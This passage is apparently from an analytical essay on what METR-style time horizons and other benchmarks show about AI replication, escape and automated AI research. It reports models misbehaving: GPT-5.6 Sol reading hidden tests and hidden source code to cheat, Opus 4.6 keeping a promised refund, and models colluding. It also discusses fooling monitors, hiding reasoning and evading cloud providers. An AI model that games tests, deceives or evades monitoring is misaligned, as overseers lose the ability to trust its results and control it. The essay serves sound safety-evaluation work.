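The tests discussed so far give levels that are similar to the software horizon or lower. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, gives a much higher level. An agent has to rebuild an entire program using its documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run but whose code it can't read. Epoch AI explains that the agent can check its work against the visible tests at any time, but about a third of the tests are hidden so that it can't simply store the right answers. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

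Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that this would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they failed under the benchmark's strict rule, though Epoch AI reasonably considers them nearly perfect. An AI worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

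By June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score on the benchmark, 56% (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). According to the announcement quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

METR had not published a time horizon for Opus 4.7 by May 2026, but six months of growth at a four-month doubling time would raise Opus 4.5's horizon to about 14 hours. At 40 hours a week, the estimate for gotree is 80 to 680 hours. With the slope used in earlier examples, an agent with a 14-hour horizon should succeed at about 19% of 80-hour tasks and 4% of 680-hour tasks. One success is therefore not very surprising, especially if the low estimate is right. A score of 56% on the whole benchmark is harder to reconcile with the curve, although some of the programs are much smaller than gotree.

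Two features of MirrorCode could inflate this comparison. Nobody timed engineers rebuilding gotree, and the estimate of two to 17 weeks is very uncertain. The original programs are also public, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others that did. It concluded that memorisation did not dominate the results, but it could not rule out some effect.

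If the comparison is even roughly right, it weakens METR's premise that a software horizon is an upper limit on practical ability. That premise allowed for agents doing worse outside the suite, but they did far better on a different kind of programming. In 2025, METR wrote that even an agent with a 20-hour horizon would usually fail at some projects, such as rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with the original. MirrorCode tasks are similar, except that the agent has documentation and tests.

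Those aids may explain much of the difference. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that agents are best at software tasks that need few new ideas and can be checked easily and with few resources. The paper tested explanations of this kind against records of METR's runs and found little or no support for any of them, which it attributes mainly to the limits of its data and method. Ease of checking is therefore a plausible explanation, but there is not yet good evidence for it from METR's own tasks.

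### Running a simulated business

Vending-Bench tests agents on a different kind of long job. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to take advantage of the agent, and some deliveries are late or never arrive. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

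Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Opus 4.6's result was about 13% of Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy. In a later version of the test in which models competed, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because competition changes how much a model can earn.

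These results look poor beside the models' software horizons, but the two can't be compared exactly. A person could make each decision quickly, so a simulated year is not a year-long task in METR's sense. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that runs of the original benchmark exceeded 20 million tokens even though the decisions were simple. Every model had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Vending-Bench therefore tests an agent's consistency over a very long run more than its ability to solve a difficult problem. The $63,000 figure was also calculated rather than earned by people playing the simulation.

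Scores depend on an agent's scruples as well as its skill. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 but was better aligned than several previous Claude models. A more honest agent might earn less without being less capable. But Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.8 described poor robustness against adversarial agents as one of the model's failures, and a post on Backlist pointed to this as another cause. If so, the newer model was worse at a skill that a rogue AI would need when others try to exploit or stop it.

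Results were similar at first when Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small, real shop in its office in 2025. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic and Andon Labs then made changes for a second phase, including switching to a newer model.

For replication, an agent only has to cover its costs, even if it earns less than the best human strategy would. The gotree run cost about $18 an hour. At that price, the $8,017 that Opus 4.6 earned in a simulated year would pay for about 450 hours of operation, or less than three weeks. Running a real shop could cost much less, since the agent could spend most of its time waiting, and computing gets cheaper. Even so, an agent that makes a profit on its trade may not earn enough to pay for its own operation.

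### Why cheap checks matter for replication

The contrast between MirrorCode and Vending-Bench matches METR's early-2026 finding that agents did well where progress was easy to check but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. For this finding, METR drew on benchmarks, companies' accounts of how they used agents, and its own open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

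A failed test in MirrorCode shows the agent exactly which output is wrong, so it can correct one fault at a time for days. A vending-machine agent can also check its balance at any time, but the balance does not show which decision was bad or how much a better strategy would have earned. Easy checks may therefore help an agent most when they also help it find its mistakes.

Agents can also ignore evidence they have. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to analyse the records. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicted the agents' error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague for information. It changed the name on its own account to the colleague's, sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A person would probably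 have noticed within minutes that something was wrong.

Replication involves both kinds of work. An agent can easily check whether a copy of a model runs on a new server, and can keep trying until it does. It is much harder for the agent to find out whether a cloud provider has become suspicious. The provider may say nothing while it investigates, and the first clear sign of a mistake may be that it closes the account, when it is too late to correct the mistake.

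A developer's internal monitoring creates a similar problem for escape. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing a hostile AI and managed to disable or fool its monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as it could with an AI's written reasoning, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. An agent monitored this way would have to plan without revealing the plan in its reasoning, which no MirrorCode task requires.

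An agent might therefore have a horizon of weeks for building the technical parts of a replicating system and a far shorter one for keeping the system hidden. If replication requires both abilities, the weaker one limits the agent. An evaluator could still argue from that weakness that the agent cannot replicate, but the evidence would come from tests of stealth and judgement rather than from the software horizon.

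An AI's weaker ability limits it more when someone is looking for it. METR concluded in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. An AI on poorly monitored machines outside those companies might get by for longer on technical skill alone.

The gap may also shrink as developers train agents against simulated opponents, because a program can easily record whether an agent was caught. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which should show how much the agents' success there depended on the lack of an opponent.

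## What does a time horizon say about automated AI research?

Much of AI research is programming, so software time horizons should be better evidence about it than about replication. METR was also more exact about AI research in November 2025, when it argued that an agent with a 20-hour horizon could not make researchers ten times faster, because people would still need too much time to check its work. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because researchers' speed and the pace of progress are different quantities, and neither follows directly from a time horizon.

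### Which parts of research do the tasks cover?

The seven RE-Bench tasks are the closest to AI research in METR's 2025 suites. They include speeding up a program for graphics chips, training GPT-2 to answer questions, and using small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. Some HCAST tasks involve similar engineering. In all of these tasks, somebody else has chosen the question, and a score measures how well the agent has answered it.

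Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth answering. *TastyBench*, a project to measure "research taste" in language models, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing good problems and noticing which odd results deserve attention) from tactical taste (designing and interpreting experiments). RE-Bench requires some tactical taste, since an agent with a limited budget has to decide what to try, but it requires almost no strategic taste. It also doesn't test whether an agent could coordinate a project in which many people and agents share a limited supply of chips, or judge whether a slightly better training run is meaningful.

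METR's newest round of tests, which Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026, includes some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America connects such weaknesses to reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. This method works well when a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

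Agents' performance is uneven even within engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Inference code is ordinary software engineering, the field that time horizons supposedly measure best. A single horizon averages over such differences, so it is a poor guide to how agents would perform on a research project that cannot proceed without the inference code.

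### The limit set by human checking

Suppose that with an agent's help, a person still spends a share r of a job's original time on giving instructions, checking the result and correcting it. Even if the agent does everything else instantly,

speed-up ≤ 1/r

A speed-up of more than ten times therefore leaves less than 10% of the original time for all human involvement.

A researcher might need 40 hours to write a program by hand. With an agent, the researcher might instead spend one hour explaining the job, three reading the code, two testing it and two correcting faults. That adds up to eight hours, so the job goes five times as fast. A faster agent would not shorten those eight hours. To go ten times as fast, the researcher would have to finish these four tasks in four hours.

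The agent's time horizon matters because failures take up time too. Suppose supervision takes a share c of the original time, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the job by hand whenever it fails. The average time, as a share of the original, is then c + (1 − p), and the speed-up is 1 / (c + 1 − p). With the slope used in earlier examples, an agent with a 20-hour horizon succeeds at about 92% of one-hour tasks and 68% of eight-hour tasks. If supervision takes 5% of the original time, one-hour tasks are done 7.8 times as fast and eight-hour tasks only 2.7 times as fast.

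This supports METR's conclusion, with some reservations. A person can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. If supervision took no time, one-hour tasks would go almost 13 times as fast, while eight-hour tasks would still go only about three times as fast. Researchers who can divide their work into small, easily checked pieces may therefore gain much more than those who can't.

The arithmetic also assumes that people do the same tasks as before, but AI changes which tasks are worth doing. A researcher might have agents try 20 ideas and check only the two that score best. Checking them takes a tiny share of the time it would have taken to try all 20 by hand, so the speed-up by that measure is huge. But without AI, the researcher would have tried only the most promising few. The real gain is therefore smaller than this speed-up suggests, though it may still be larger than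 the gain from doing the old tasks faster. METR separated "speed" from "value" in its 2026 survey because people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that would otherwise not have been worth doing.

### Why a horizon does not convert into a speed-up

To estimate from a time horizon how much AI speeds up its research, a company would need to know how its researchers divided their time before AI and how long their tasks took. It would also need to know how often agents succeed at those tasks, how much time people spend supervising the agents, and what people do with the time they save. A time horizon provides only an estimate of success rates, and it is based on different tasks from the ones the company's researchers do.

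Companies have begun to publish some of the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers how researchers allocate their time, how much the company spends on agents relative to human labour, and how many experiments it runs. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that agents do three days of work for every day OpenAI's researchers work. If that work were as valuable as the researchers' own, the combined output would be four times what the researchers produce alone. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase by less than such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

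Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to compare models' time horizons on benchmarks with their horizons on real work at the two companies. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam's other ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

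These figures seem to strongly support METR's premise that benchmarks overstate practical ability, but the gap looks especially large at an 80% success rate. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks must have a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, at least ten times their 80% horizon. On METR's own tasks, the ratio is only about four or five. Agents at OpenAI seem to fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague or impossible requests. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

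Failures like these may waste little of a researcher's time, because someone who notices within a minute that an agent has misunderstood can ask again. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes shows that the agents cannot replace the researcher, but it does not measure how much they help.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, first author on METR's time-horizon paper, tries to estimate the real gain (Kwa 2026).

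Kwa starts with a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research output Y depends on the amount of code C and the amount of everything else N:

Y = C^s × N^(1−s)

Here s is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of M^s, which Kwa calls researcher uplift. If M is 8 and s is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8, so AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.8 times as fast.

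The model assumes that code can replace other work to a particular degree. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and writing, researchers should spend the time they save on those activities, but if code can replace other work, they should spend even more time coding. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation for different values of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

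| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), the value at which the effects of substitution nearly cancel. Kwa also found that a strict bottleneck in other work could not have limited code output. If researchers spent half their time on other work that AI did not speed up, and extra code were useless without more of that work, even infinitely fast coding could only double code output, which is the 1/r limit with r equal to one half. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code, so either the bottleneck is not strict or much of the new code adds little to research.

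The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 70% would give 4.3.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. AI may also use more lines for the same function. In METR's first productivity trial, changes made with AI were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long as those made without it. Adjusting for the central figure of 1.83 would lower the uplift to about two. METR's staff also now generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

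Kwa thought the uplift was probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagreed. The doubts lower the estimate more when combined. If AI code were one and a half times as long for the same function, and half of it were nearly worthless, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 2.7 and the uplift to 1.6. On the other hand, Kwa's main calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. In a March 2026 survey by Anthropic, the median staff estimate was that AI had increased their output fourfold, though developers in METR's first trial also believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

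In April, Anthropic had said that AI's contribution fell well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa's estimate is compatible with that statement, because research also requires computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 would multiply the pace of progress by only 1.77. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

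### What METR found inside Anthropic

In May 2026, METR found Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 inadequate. It objected to the size and wording of the staff survey, and to Anthropic's counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR said that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It recommended larger surveys with finer response options, as well as earlier indicators of AI progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

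Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then studied acceleration from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

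AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR therefore concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other causes probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

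The effect could be much smaller. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could fit a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change in pace. Adding unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. On that reading, AI's continuing contribution is smaller, because the jump accounts for part of the gain.

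Another possible cause is that developers got better at training models on tasks that are easy to check automatically. AECI could then rise faster without a similar improvement in abilities that are harder to check. Epoch AI found acceleration across the industry mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use automatic checks in training. METR's estimate likewise covers only well-specified tasks.

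"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress. *General capability* argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. Suppose the top score rises by 15 points in one year and 30 in the next. If points near the top of the scale represent half as much improvement as those lower down, progress has not accelerated. An index can therefore show convincingly that newer models are better without reliably showing whether they are improving twice as fast.

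METR may have had better evidence than the index, but Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for such work. This independence makes METR's conclusions more credible, but others still cannot check them.

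### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated the speedup in three steps.

First, models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra used a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share in it. Second, algorithmic progress requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four to nine times. Third, ideas get harder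 to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the faster pace. Cotra therefore suggested an uplift of about ten times, but called it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a similar figure, about 12.

Kwa's formula, by contrast, requires an uplift of only 3.5 for a doubling. It combines all research labour and computing power in a single step and does not account for ideas getting harder to find. The same measured acceleration can therefore imply that researchers are 3.5 or 10 times as fast, depending on the model.

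Cotra's result is also sensitive to METR's estimate. With the equal shares in the example above, an acceleration of 1.9 requires algorithmic progress to be 2.8 times as fast, which takes 7.8 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. An acceleration of 1.4 requires algorithmic progress to be only 1.8 times as fast, which takes 3.2 times as much labour. Cotra's figure of ten is therefore much less secure than METR's finding that progress has accelerated.

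Kwa's model gives another reason to doubt a tenfold uplift. With half of researchers' time spent on code, coding alone could produce that uplift only if code output rose a hundredfold. If the uplift was about ten, AI must also have been speeding up most of the rest of research. METR found no sign that AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". AI might still have made people much faster at thinking through ideas and analysing results, but that would be a larger change than the data on code show.

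If Cotra is right, Anthropic had reached roughly the tenfold speed-up of METR's 2025 threshold by October 2026, while people still directed the work.

### Choosing experiments

Beyond coding, AI could help by choosing experiments that yield more information from the same chips. This would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, which was Rein's main reason to doubt that automated research would lead to rapid progress. If an AI's choices yielded twice as much information from the same computing power, algorithmic progress in Cotra's simple model would be √2 (about 1.4) times as fast, even without additional labour. A company would gain that much only if the AI's choices yielded twice as much information as its own researchers' choices across all its experiments.

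An evaluator could test this skill by giving a model and human experts the same research problem and comparing how much computing power each used to reach an answer. This would measure only tactical taste, because the evaluator would already have chosen the problem.

For the evaluations that METR's staff judged useless, the models had to work out what was worth measuring, which required something closer to strategic taste. A model could investigate questions well and still be poor at finding ones worth investigating.

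Strategic taste is harder to test because there is often no result to check a judgement against. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether a model, given two proposals for AI safety research, picks the one that experienced researchers preferred. It contains 92 pairs, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it rightly disagreed with them. Measuring the computing power used to reach an answer avoids this problem, but it only works when the answer can be checked.

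### Acceleration before full automation

AI research could speed up dangerously while people still do part of it. METR raised this possibility in its May review, and its October assessment describes what may be an early case, in which progress has roughly doubled although AI cannot run the most important work alone. A test of whether a model can replace a researcher would not have detected this speedup.

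Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for doubling the pace of progress and for replacing its research staff. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report of August 2026 said that research had sped up considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

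METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought it already had. The numbers are close enough to that threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, that whether it has been met depends on how it is worded. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made it only about 1.7 times as fast. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, not that AI alone double the pace.

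A threshold that counts only AI's contribution can also leave out much of the total speed-up. In an example from Kwa, computing power grows eightfold over two years while researchers become 3.5 times as fast. Research then advances about five times as fast as before, although AI alone has only just doubled the pace.

Faster progress is dangerous mainly because people have less time to notice problems and respond. METR's assessment took 11 weeks. In that time, a developer working at twice the old pace makes about five months' worth of progress, and one working at ten times the old pace makes more than two years' worth. The developer can use unreleased models to build their successors, so the models outsiders assess may no longer represent what the developer has.

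How quickly the problem grows depends on whether acceleration leads to further acceleration. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, so a doubled pace does not establish that runaway acceleration has begun. Readers cannot judge which effect is stronger because the details of the bottlenecks are redacted.

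Time horizons are a poor warning of this kind of acceleration because people can compensate for an agent's weaknesses by choosing the question, dividing it into pieces the agent can handle, and discarding bad results. An agent that could not do a month-long project alone might therefore help a team finish it in a week.

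## Can the tests still set an upper limit when a model nears their ceiling or cheats?

To argue that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails because they are too hard for it. If the model passes nearly everything, the test is saturated and its score gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. If the model fails for another reason, such as a fault in the task, the failure isn't evidence of inability. By mid-2026 METR had both problems.

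### The supply of long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1, METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks from January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than in the old suite. The added long tasks still made METR's estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR said even the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

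Results on 31 tasks leave wide uncertainty about a model's time horizon. Suppose a model solves half of them. If each task is an independent pass or fail, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 32% to 68%. With the slope of 0.82 used in earlier examples, that is a factor of about 2.5 in task length either way, so an estimate of 16 hours would be compatible with anything from 6.5 to 39 hours. This calculation is rough because METR's method also uses the shorter tasks and allows for tasks that resemble each other.

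On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. It estimated the model's horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends much further above 16 hours than below it because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results could contradict a high estimate.

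METR's 2025 argument used a time horizon of 20 hours as its working limit. The suite worked well for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because that model failed many tasks. But the suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so it can't establish that a model's time horizon is below 20 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview includes values both above and below 20 hours.

METR could write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Getting three successful attempts at each of 30 new 40-hour tasks would mean paying for 3,600 hours of work, plus the time spent on failed attempts. The successful attempts alone would take over 1,000 hours more than all the human attempts in the original study. If horizons double every four months, making the longest tasks twice as long would keep the suite useful for only about four more months.

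In June, METR (2026) tried to set an upper limit quickly for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that every public model tested by METR had failed. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that these tasks could not set an upper limit and that it would need additional hard tasks to do so. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research fully and reliably on frontier projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident judgement would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

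### What the choice of curve does near the ceiling

When a model fails few tasks, its horizon depends heavily on how METR fits the curve. METR explored this in a note from March 2026, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. METR had just corrected an error in its fitting procedure, which penalised steep curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The note then tried other changes:

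| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Pretend the model passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only the private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

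The hypothetical record is better than Opus 4.6's real one but gives a shorter horizon, 9 hours. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. The formula can fit these failures only by flattening the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to correct it. An evaluator with a ten-hour cut-off would therefore flag the real model but clear an improved version that made fewer careless mistakes. The flat curve also explains why Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon, when METR had expected about a quarter for the agents it projected in November 2025.

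Errors in the human times matter because METR has often overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times. About 80% of human attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. The size of the correction to the horizon is very uncertain, though. The note treats anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction as possible.

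Most of these changes shorten the horizon, so METR's standard figure is the more cautious one for a safety judgement. The resulting horizons also stay within that figure's interval. The author thought the selection of tasks added more uncertainty than the choice of curve, and no curve can make up for the lack of 50-hour tasks.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating was a further problem when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 in June 2026. METR detected more of it than for any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests. In another task, it found hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

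Sol's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of four months, that is a year and a half of progress. Seven months earlier, when METR accepted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating runs and dropped some faulty tasks, the model's horizon almost doubled.

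No rule for scoring cheating can establish how often a model would have succeeded honestly. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, tries honestly and fails at two, and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, it might have solved none of the five or all of them, so its honest success rate could be between 30% and 80%. The 60% figure assumes that the model would have done as well on those five tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

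METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure is therefore sensible for measuring what a model has proved it can do. But an inability argument needs a figure that the model's true ability is unlikely to exceed, and this rule gives the lowest figure available.

METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure depends on which runs METR identified as cheating and on the decision to fail them. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which the suite is reliable. Excluding the runs identified as cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

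METR instead based its conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. These led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that Sol reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

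Unlike METR's November 2025 argument, this one compares Sol with other models rather than with the level of ability a threat requires, so it works only if those models are safe. Months of public use can provide some evidence that they are. But if evaluators clear each model because it is only a little better than the last, models can reach a dangerous level through small improvements without any single comparison revealing it. The trend is also a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it, which a direct measurement is supposed to determine.

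METR's conclusion about Sol is also narrower. It ruled out only full automation of AI research, a standard it had criticised in its May review of Anthropic's evidence, and drew no separate conclusion about rogue replication.

### Is cheating a failure?

Sol's results also raise a question of validity, because METR's standard rule may exclude from the horizon some of the skill that makes a model dangerous. The rule disqualifies a run if the model finds an unintended route through a computer system, but an AI trying to escape its developer's control or obtain computing power would look for such routes.

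The reply is that exploiting a flawed test is different from doing the task. A model that finds the hidden answer to a 20-hour problem has not shown that it can do 20 hours of programming. Tests have hidden answers and scoring programs because somebody has to grade them, but an AI trying to keep a server running during an investigation has no answer to find. Test environments are also rarely as well defended as a developer's most valuable systems, and an agent that fails to get past a barrier in a test usually loses nothing by trying again.

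The reply is right that 270 hours is not a credible measure of Sol's ability at anything, but the cheating runs may still be useful evidence. An evaluator could estimate how long a skilled person would need to find the same shortcut. If it would take 20 minutes, the model has succeeded at a 20-minute security task, which is not very alarming. If a specialist would need three days, the run is important evidence about escape, however long the original task was. METR's human times don't provide this estimate, because they measure how long people take to do the tasks as set.

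How to score cheating also depends on the threat, so a single time horizon can't serve for both AI research and escape. In AI research, an agent that makes a training run look faster by tampering with the measurement has achieved nothing, and somebody has to spend time finding that out, so it is correct to count the run as a failure. For escape, the same behaviour might be the most relevant thing the agent did.

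A model may also cheat on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR thinks cheating rates depend partly on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks. Rewording either could therefore raise or lower Sol's horizon under the standard rule, even if its ability stayed the same. METR could narrow the range by repeating the runs with clearer rules and repaired tasks, but a more capable model is likely to find faults that earlier ones missed.

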